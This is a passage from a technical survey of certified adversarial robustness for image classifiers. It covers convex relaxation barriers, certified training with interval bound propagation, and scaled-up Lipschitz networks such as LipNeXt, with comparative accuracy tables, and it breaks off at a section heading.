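The barrier applies to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, overcame it by relating each neuron's output to its separate inputs. For example, the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 is x₂ + c, where c = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation only requires c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so when both inputs are 1 it allows c = 1/2, and x₂ + c can reach 3/2. Considering the inputs separately gives c ≤ x₁ and c ≤ 1 − x₂, and the second inequality gives x₂ + c ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

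A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but finding the one that a proposed solution violates most takes only linear time, so the program can add them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested this on the first 1,000 MNIST test images with an ordinarily trained network of six layers of 100 neurons, at an l-infinity radius of 0.026. DeepPoly certified 160 images and the triangle relaxation 201. A fast method that replaces some of DeepPoly's upper lines with the new inequalities certified 279 in about nine seconds each, a sixth of the time the triangle relaxation took. Adding the inequalities to the linear program certified 429 but took more than two minutes per image. An attack failed on 842 images, which left 413 undecided. For nine layers of 200 neurons, the linear program took almost an hour per image.

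Other methods enclose several neurons at once. kPoly, which does this for small groups of neurons in the same layer, certified 441 images on the six-layer network. On a small, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the triangle relaxation certified 373 images, the strengthened linear program 398, and kPoly 399, while the attack failed on 482 images.

Semidefinite relaxations use products of variables. In the version that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced in 2018, y = max(0, v) becomes y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y² = yv. The last equation forces y to be 0 or v. The program then treats each product of two variables as a new variable and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is. The relaxation can capture interactions between neurons in a layer, but Salman and colleagues note that it is sometimes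 tighter than the triangle relaxation and sometimes looser. For the two neurons that cancel, it also gives 1/2, because the averages over x = −1 and x = 1, with c = max(0, x) and d = 0, satisfy every constraint, and c − d averages 1/2.

The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, so a network with 65,000 neurons needs more than four billion entries. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids building the matrix. It uses semidefinite programming to derive tighter linear bounds, then propagates them as CROWN does. It applies to l2 balls, for which ordinary bound propagation is especially loose. In theory, the new bounds can be up to √n times tighter for a one-neuron network and a ball centred at zero. A box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so treating each coordinate separately can loosen the bounds by the same factor. In experiments, *SDP-CROWN*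 outperformed earlier verifiers on l2 perturbations and ran on models with more than 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which are too large for conventional linear and semidefinite programs.

### What a network can express under a relaxation

Developers who can choose the network might avoid the barrier by finding another one that computes the same function and has tight bounds. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study when such a network exists. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it returns the exact minimum and maximum of the output for every box of inputs. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, which include every function a ReLU network can compute.

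| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN or DeepPoly with a fixed slope | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value of x shows why intervals fail on convex functions. A network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, intervals bound each term by 1 and the sum by 2, while the triangle relaxation bounds the terms by (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no ReLU network computing this function has exact interval bounds for every range of inputs. Tighter relaxations are also precise for more networks. If a network has one neuron for each of k changes of slope, the triangle relaxation is precise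 for all 2ᵏ choices of which side of its slope change each neuron is active on, whereas the fixed-slope relaxation with λ = 0 is precise for only one.

Even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for the maximum of two inputs, however many layers or neurons the network has. Any finite network has a small region around a point where x₁ = x₂ in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the line x₁ = x₂. Baader and colleagues show that the network can then be reduced to a single ReLU plus a linear term without loosening the bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), for which the triangle bound is 3/2 instead of 1.

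This limit applies only to exact bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function and any error ε, some finite ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the true ones. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it.

### The universal barrier

Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations do not remove the barrier altogether, even though they are precise for the maximum. They consider the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which encloses all the neurons of a layer together in the smallest convex set, regardless of computation time.

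Their counterexample needs only one input, x, between −1 and 1. The first layer computes u₁ = max(0, x + 1) and u₂ = max(0, x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). The smallest convex set containing this bent path also contains the straight line between its ends, and therefore the point (1, 1/2), which no input reaches. The rest of the network computes

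2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 1/2|,

which is at least 1 everywhere on the path but 0 at (1, 1/2). Constraints from later layers cannot remove a point from an earlier layer's set, so every layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as desired.

Enclosing several consecutive layers together would solve this case. But a deeper network can compute the same function with extra layers between the two parts, each of which only copies its input. With enough of these extra layers, no group of layers that the relaxation encloses together contains both parts. Mao and colleagues use this to show that a relaxation that encloses any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, still fails on some network. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh activations and have formalised their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

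This theorem holds however much computation each convex set takes, so unlike the hardness results for exact verification, it does not depend on P ≠ NP. But it is a worst-case result about specially built networks. A verifier could delete layers that copy their input. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much a multi-neuron relaxation loses on a trained classifier.

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make the bounds exact. The first adds neurons to the network without changing its answers in the region under study. Their abstract promises a polynomial number of carefully designed neurons, and the construction in the proof needs only two for each output z. If m and M are the smallest and largest values of z in the region, the added neurons compute

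m + max(0, z − m) − max(0, z − M).

This leaves every value between m and M unchanged and clips anything outside that range. A multi-neuron relaxation tracks the two new neurons together, so its bounds are exactly m and M, however loose they were before. But m and M are the numbers the verifier is meant to compute, and the paper acknowledges that the transformation is not practical. Still, it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, which is not true of the triangle relaxation.

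The second way is to split the input region into convex pieces, each of which stays convex as it passes through every layer. The relaxation is then exact on each piece, and the overall minimum is the smallest of the results. The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs one after another, branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) pieces to obtain exact bounds, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while the multi-neuron relaxation needs only one. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over branching orders, the multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one. Their count assumes that the search continues until the bounds are exact. A robustness verifier can stop as soon as it proves that the lead is positive, so the saving in practice may be smaller. Each piece also takes more computation,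 because enclosing a whole layer is slow in a large network, and finding suitable convex pieces can be slow too. Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

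## Interval-trained networks on CIFAR-10

Certified training uses bounds that take little compute and adjusts the network's weights until those bounds are good enough. For l-infinity certificates, the best methods for ReLU networks all use interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest of the common relaxations.

### Training on a bound

For an image whose true class is t, ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss

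ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y_t)),

where yᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Robust training should lower the largest value that this loss takes in the perturbation ball, but computing that value is generally intractable. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked input instead, which may be too low because a stronger attack may exist. Certified training replaces each difference yᵢ − y_t with an upper bound that holds throughout the ball, so its loss is never below the true worst case.

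For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the interval rule turns a box with centre m and half-widths r into one with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with 0.

Gradient descent can tighten these bounds by changing the weights. Suppose a network outputs w(c − d), where w is positive and c and d are identical neurons with values between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, so the ordinary loss does not depend on w. But the interval bounds are −w and w, so the interval loss falls as w shrinks, and training gradually removes the useless pair.

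A training step with IBP takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. Training starts at a radius of zero and slowly raises it to the target. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses 120 of 240 passes through the training images for this increase.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter relaxations, which certify more images on an ordinary network, also train better networks. They trained small convolutional networks with five relaxations, using the same relaxation for training and certification. The second column of the table measures how much each relaxation can certify on a fixed MNIST network with ordinary training, as the area under the curve of certified share against radius. The other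 columns give certified accuracy in per cent after certified training.

| Relaxation | Strength on an ordinary network | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN with IBP for the inner layers | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the best results on both datasets. The hBox relaxation is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, and its best possible weights must be at least as good. It still did worse, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds, which they call continuity and sensitivity.

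CROWN's bounds are discontinuous because it places a line of slope 0 or 1 under each undecided ReLU and switches between them. For example, with an input x between −1 and 1 and the output 1 + max(0, x + w), CROWN uses slope 0 while w is between −1 and 0, and its lower bound on the output is 1. When w exceeds 0, it switches to slope 1 and the lower bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop, so a training step can end at much worse weights. The hBox relaxation has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable, whereas the bounds of IBP and Fast-Lin change continuously.

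Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, an IBP bound changes piecewise linearly. In Fast-Lin and CROWN, the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the weights, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. For k ReLU layers with M neurons each, the degree is at most 2 × 3^(k−1) × M^k, or 5.4 billion for four layers of 100 neurons each. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck. Of the five relaxations, only IBP is both continuous and insensitive.

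The five relaxations differ in several ways, so the table alone can't separate the causes. In a more controlled experiment on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. With a constant widening, certified accuracy was 80.0 per cent. They also tried widenings that were never larger than that constant but jumped as the bounds changed. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent with few jumps, but with very many it fell to 57.0 per cent and varied widely between runs. Discontinuity can therefore outweigh tightness, but only when it is severe. They also modified the existing relaxations to repair one property at a time, but this often damaged another property, and none of the modified relaxations did better than IBP.

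One exception to the paradox is that CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines losses from CROWN and IBP, can do better than IBP alone. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that CROWN-IBP certified 57.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, against 56.0 for IBP, but 32.6 per cent at 8/255, against 35.3 for IBP.

### What interval training does to the weights

IBP can work as a training method because training changes the network until the intervals are no longer loose. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a ratio called tightness. For an input box with half-widths r and two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and no ReLU between them, the smallest box that contains all the outputs has half-widths |W₂W₁|r, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. Tightness is the first divided by the second, so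 it is 1 when the interval bounds are exact and close to 0 when they are very loose.

The bounds are exact for every input box only if, for each pair of input and output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. This severely restricts the signs of the entries in W₂W₁. If all the entries of the matrices are nonzero, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others, so with ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

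Mao and colleagues compute a ReLU network's tightness near each image with every neuron held in its current state. On a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 gave a tightness of 0.007 and IBP training gave 0.977. The IBP-trained network's intervals were almost exact, but it classified only 42.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 69.3 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

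### Attacks and smaller boxes

A developer can avoid some of this loss by using a complete verifier, which doesn't need exact interval bounds. The training loss then no longer has to be a valid upper bound, because the certificate comes from a separate program after training. Recent methods use this freedom to combine intervals with attacks:

- IBP-R trains on attacked inputs and uses interval bounds as a light penalty.
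- SABR runs an attack to find a bad input and propagates only a small box around it, with radius λε. At λ = 1 it is the same as IBP, and at λ = 0 it is adversarial training.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller box.
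- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, (1 − a) × attack loss + a × interval loss, with a fixed weight a.

If the attack takes M steps, a training step of SABR or MTL-IBP takes about (M + 2) times as long as an ordinary one. TAPS takes longer because it runs a separate attack for every class.

At a small radius, these methods improve both kinds of accuracy. On the four-layer network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found a tightness of 0.803 for IBP, with 63.0 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 51.3 per cent certified. SABR lowered tightness to 0.182 and raised the two accuracies to 75.6 and 57.7 per cent. IBP-R had a tightness of 0.033, and its published accuracies were higher still, at 78.2 and 62.0 per cent. At 8/255, however, IBP-R certified only 27.9 per cent, against 31.0 for IBP and 31.2 for SABR, which both had a tightness of at least 0.95. Larger radii seem to require tight intervals.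 Melis and colleagues likewise give the interval loss a weight of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

A less restricted network also takes longer to verify. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test images took Melis and colleagues about three days at 2/255 and ten hours at 8/255, on part of an A100 graphics card. Only a small part of the difference arose because more images were classified correctly at 2/255 and therefore had to be checked.

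### Wider or deeper

The standard architecture in this field is CNN7, a convolutional network with seven layers of weights. Mao and colleagues varied its width and depth to test whether larger networks do better, and found that the two have different effects.

The random initial weights are part of the explanation. For two linear layers with n neurons between them, tightness starts at about √(π/(2n)), which is 0.056 for 500 neurons. Doubling the width reduces this by a factor of only 1.4. Each further pair of layers of the same width multiplies the upper limit on tightness by this value again, so four layers of width 500 start at no more than about 0.003 and six at no more than 0.0002. Training has to compensate by restricting the weights, and deeper networks need more restriction.

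Mao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by training networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP. They measured certified accuracy on the training images to see how well each network could fit the data. This accuracy rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should be able to fit more. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that IBP restricted the deepest networks most. They then kept seven layers and varied the width from 0.5 to 16 times that of a standard CNN7. As width increased, certified training accuracy rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness slowly fell.

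The gains from width were small on test images. The table compares the certified accuracy, in per cent, that a complete verifier established for a CNN7 of standard width and for one twice as wide.

| Test data and radius | Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 |
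| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 |

Mao and colleagues' figures show that extra width slightly lowered certified accuracy for IBP at 8/255, although they write that it improved certified accuracy in every setting. Extra width matters much more in narrow networks. On MNIST at radius 0.1, widening a fully connected network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.7 to 79.9 per cent.

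A second theorem helps to explain why interval-trained networks need wide layers. If the data vary in only k directions within a much larger input space, a layer with k neurons is enough to compress each input and reconstruct it perfectly. But a box around an input grows in the process, because its sides generally don't line up with those k directions. If the directions are random and k is 100, the smallest box around the reconstructed inputs is about 8 times as wide as the original box, and the box that IBP computes is about 64 times as wide as the original. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this error by copying each value.

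### The best results

Published results are hard to compare because papers use different verifiers and training schedules, and often copy their baseline results from older papers. *CTBENCH* retrained CNN7 with each of the main methods, tuned them all carefully, and used one verifier throughout. It also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using averages over a batch of images.

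After retuning, much of the newer methods' advantage at large radii disappeared. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from the published 0.47 percentage points to 0.13. At 2/255, the lead fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 but remained large.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images ("clean") and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, both as percentages. The first four rows come from *CTBENCH* and the rest from Melis and colleagues, who took the figures for CC-DIST and SortNet from earlier papers. AD-CERT, their method, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with one that uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. CC-DIST also learns from such a teacher. All the methods except SortNet train ReLU networks.

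| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

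With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 91.3 per cent of the unaltered images correctly. Every method in the table therefore loses more than nine points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and more than 35 at 8/255.

The certified accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255 has hardly changed in five years. An improved version of IBP reached 34.97 per cent in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.84 in 2026. On 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. Results also vary between training runs. Melis and colleagues found a mean of 35.05 per cent over three runs of MTL-IBP, with a standard deviation of 0.90. At 2/255, certified accuracy has clearly improved, from 52.85 per cent in 2021 to 65.08.

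### Networks built from distances

SortNet's lead of more than four points at 8/255 comes from a different architecture. SortNet builds on l-infinity distance networks, in which each neuron outputs the l-infinity distance between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, plus a constant. If every input changes by at most ε, each neuron's output also changes by at most ε. This bound carries through every layer, so it holds for the whole network at any depth. If the top class's score leads by more than 2ε, no such change can alter the predicted class.

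Such networks are hard to train because the l-infinity distance depends only on the input that differs most from its stored value, so each neuron passes a gradient back to just one of its inputs. The 2021 paper on boosting l-infinity distance nets raised certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.30 to 40.06 per cent, mainly by changing the loss function. SortNet added little to that figure a year later.

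SortNet loses this advantage at smaller radii. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is about eight points lower than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is more than eleven points lower. One likely reason is that SortNet's architecture limits the network's sensitivity equally at every radius, whereas a developer can relax the interval penalty on a ReLU network when the radius is small.

### TinyImageNet and larger networks

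TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the usual radius is 1/255. In *CTBENCH*, IBP certifies 19.8 per cent of the test images and MTL-IBP 27.7 per cent. AD-CERT reaches 28.2 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 40.1 per cent, while SortNet certifies 18.2 per cent. Part of the shortfall comes from the small network, CNN7, which classifies only 48.0 per cent of the images correctly even with ordinary training.

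Designers of image classifiers have usually gained accuracy by adding layers, but interval training works poorly in deep networks. Extra neurons may also go unused. IBP tends to switch neurons off because a neuron that is off throughout the ball adds no error to the bounds. On CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* found that adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, but none of the certified training methods did.

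The methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, *CTBENCH* found 452 of 10,000 test images that none of six certified training methods could certify. If the methods had failed independently, there would have been almost none.

Interval arithmetic cannot give precise bounds for functions with points of non-invertibility, according to a 2022 theorem by Mirman, Baader and Vechev that Mao and colleagues cite. The absolute value of x has such a point at zero, where it stops falling and starts rising, repeating its earlier values. A classifier's scores must also change direction if, for example, inputs near −1 and 1 belong to one class and inputs near 0 to another.

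This theorem does not explain the low scores on CIFAR-10, because it rules out only exact bounds. The 2020 approximation theorem still guarantees that some network has arbitrarily close bounds. Jovanović and colleagues point out that trained networks are still far from what the 2020 theorem allows. Nobody has shown how large a network would have to be to get close on photographs, or how to train one.

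## Lipschitz networks scaled to two billion parameters

Designers can avoid interval training's difficulty with deep networks by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, since a stack of such layers cannot increase it either. Hu and colleagues used this approach in LipNeXt, which they published in January 2026 and scaled to two billion parameters. Its certificates are for l2 balls.

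### From a margin to a radius

Let F be the function that turns an image into a list of class scores. Its l2 Lipschitz constant is L if

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ.

Suppose that class A has the highest score at x and leads class B by a margin m. If a perturbation changes the two scores by a and b, the lead becomes m + a − b, so the attacker needs b − a to reach m. The Lipschitz condition limits a² + b² to at most L²‖δ‖₂². Within that limit, b − a is largest when the attacker lowers A and raises B by the same amount, L‖δ‖₂/√2, which makes the difference √2 × L‖δ‖₂. If m is the lead over the runner-up, no other class can overtake A either until the perturbation reaches the size

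r = m / (L√2).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354. This is enough for 72/255 (0.282) but not for 108/255 (0.424), which takes a margin of about 0.6. Certifying a radius of 1 takes a margin of 1.41. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten.

Almost every feed-forward network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant L, but its value is not known after ordinary training, and computing it exactly is NP-hard. The certificate is useful only if the designer has a tight upper bound on L and the network still separates the classes by wide margins.

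### Why the layers should be orthogonal

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product exceeds one million, while the true constant is still 1. In an ordinary trained network, the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the product can be far too large and the certified radius far too small.

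Orthogonal matrices remove this error. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, and it then preserves the length of every vector. It stretches no direction more than another, so the product of the constants is exactly 1 however many such layers the network has.

A ReLU activation between layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps all negative values to zero, so distances can shrink and the bound becomes loose again. Lipschitz networks therefore tend to use activations that preserve more information, such as MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, or the absolute value. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so in a stack of square orthogonal layers with this activation, the matrix of derivatives is orthogonal at almost every input.

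The certified radius can still be smaller than the true one. Brau and colleagues point out that, for two classes, a score with Lipschitz constant 1 equals the distance to the decision boundary only if it changes at the maximum rate all the way there. If the score falls more slowly, the boundary is farther away than the certified radius.

Standard transformers do not fit this scheme because of attention, the operation in which each token (for images, usually a small patch) becomes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the sensitivity of the output grows with the size of the input. For example, take three one-dimensional tokens with values 0, t and −t, and set all of the layer's weights to 1. The output for the first token is 0. Raising that token by a small amount h changes its output by about

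h × (1 + 2t²)/3,

which is h for t = 1 but about 67h for t = 10. No single constant covers every t. Pixel values are bounded, so a transformer still has some finite constant on images, but it may be very large. Researchers have tried replacing the products with distances or with cosine similarities, which do have a bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

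### LiResNet and BRONet

Gradient descent doesn't normally keep weights orthogonal, so designers have to enforce the constraint another way. LiResNet, an earlier network from Hu's group, does so through the training loss, which penalises the product of the blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants. The program estimates each constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the block's weights until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch.

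Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonality into the weights instead. Their network, BRONet, learns an unrestricted matrix V with more rows than columns and computes the weights of most of its layers from it:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged, so it preserves lengths. A convolution applies the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position of an image. To make it preserve lengths too, the program uses a Fourier transform to split it into one matrix for each spatial frequency, makes each matrix orthogonal, and transforms the result back. The constraint is exact in theory, but every such layer requires complex arithmetic.

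An orthogonal network can still have tiny margins, so the loss must encourage wider ones. A common method subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that the network has to win by more than that amount. Lai and colleagues found that this can waste capacity, because a network with a small constant cannot give every image a wide margin. Their logit annealing loss is

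−T × (1 − p)^β × ln p,

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after the subtraction, T is a temperature that smooths the probabilities, and β is 5 in most experiments. At p = 0.5 the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss to 1/32 of its usual value, and at p = 0.9 to 1/100,000, so training concentrates on images whose margins are still narrow. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284.

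The type of layer seems to matter less than these differences in construction suggest. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of Lipschitz layer into the same overall architecture and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent, although memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for some methods.

### How LipNeXt works

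LipNeXt has neither convolutions nor attention. An image enters a block as a grid of positions, each with C numbers called channels, and the block carries out these steps:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves some of the channels by one position and leaves the others in place.
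4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which undoes R, and then by a second orthogonal matrix M.
5. It adds a constant to each channel and applies the activation.

Adding the same number to two inputs, multiplying both by an orthogonal matrix, or rearranging their values in the same way does not change the distance between them. The activation cannot increase that distance, so the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

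Only the shift in step 3 passes information between positions. By default, one sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions, and values that leave the grid at one edge return at the opposite edge. Removing the shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent. Shifting all the channels instead lowered it to 67.4 per cent, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

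Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately. If the edges wrap around, such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem as printed is slightly too general, because on an image three pixels wide, a kernel with 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in one row also preserves every distance. The theorem holds for a k by k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which covers the usual small kernels.

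The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 it can reproduce MinMax after a rotation, because the larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The default is β = 0.75. The choice of activation had little effect, since all the versions Hu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 were within one percentage point of one another. At the end of the network, a pooling layer replaces each channel's values across the grid with their l2 norm, which also has a constant of 1.

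Training keeps R and M orthogonal by rotating them. An ordinary gradient step adds a small matrix to the weights and generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies by an orthogonal matrix. In the basic form of the method, with weights X, gradient G and step size η, the program computes

A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2  and replaces X with X × exp(−ηA).

Transposing A reverses its sign, and the exponential of any matrix with this property is orthogonal. For two-by-two matrices, the exponential is a rotation by a small angle. LipNeXt uses a version of the Adam optimizer, which replaces the current gradient with running averages.

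Matrix exponentials are slow to compute for large matrices, but the steps in large networks are small. When the exponent B has a size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.05, the program approximates the exponential as I + B + B²/2. It adds one or two more terms for slightly larger steps. In the two-by-two case, this approximation stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million per step. The errors accumulate, so the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data. Omitting this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

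BRONet computes orthogonal weights during every forward and backward pass, whereas LipNeXt does extra work to keep its weights orthogonal only when it updates them, using at most five matrix multiplications. LipNeXt can also train in a 16-bit format, although its Lipschitz constant of 1 then depends on rounding errors. One pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with one billion parameters on a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

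### Width, depth and two billion parameters

Each block has two C-by-C matrices, so the parameter count grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. Hu and colleagues tested deeper and wider networks on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at an l2 radius of 1.

| Parameters | 32 layers, increasing width | Width 2,048, increasing depth |
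|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 (width 1,024) | 22.4 (8 layers) |
| 128 million | 24.5 (width 1,456) | 24.7 (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 26.2 (width 2,048) | 26.2 (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 28.2 (width 2,896) | 26.9 (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 30.0 (width 4,096) | 26.8 (128 layers) |

Widening the network added about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, with no sign of the gains slowing. Each increase in depth helped less than the last, and extra layers had stopped helping by 64 layers.

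The finding on depth is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of five networks with one billion parameters each, 32 layers again gave the best result, 30.0 per cent, but the combination of 128 layers and width 2,048 scored 28.9 per cent, compared with 26.8 in the table. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the average gain from doubling the parameters. If the higher figure is right, going from 64 to 128 layers still helped.

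Hu and colleagues trained separate networks on all 1,000 classes for the radii 36/255 and 1. The next table compares their accuracies, in per cent, with those of smaller designs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
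| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at 36/255. If every further doubling added 1.3 points, certifying half of the images at radius 1 would take about 21 more doublings, or four quadrillion parameters. This is a crude extrapolation from two networks, but even at the 1.8 points per doubling on the 400-class problem, it would take 15 or 16 doublings.

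No single network has the best figures in both halves of the table. The two-billion-parameter network trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 16 points fewer than the one trained for 36/255. Hu and colleagues report an eight-point improvement at radius 1, but they compare their network with a LiResNet that has about one fortieth as many parameters, so the improvement combines the effects of size and design.

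### Size compared with data

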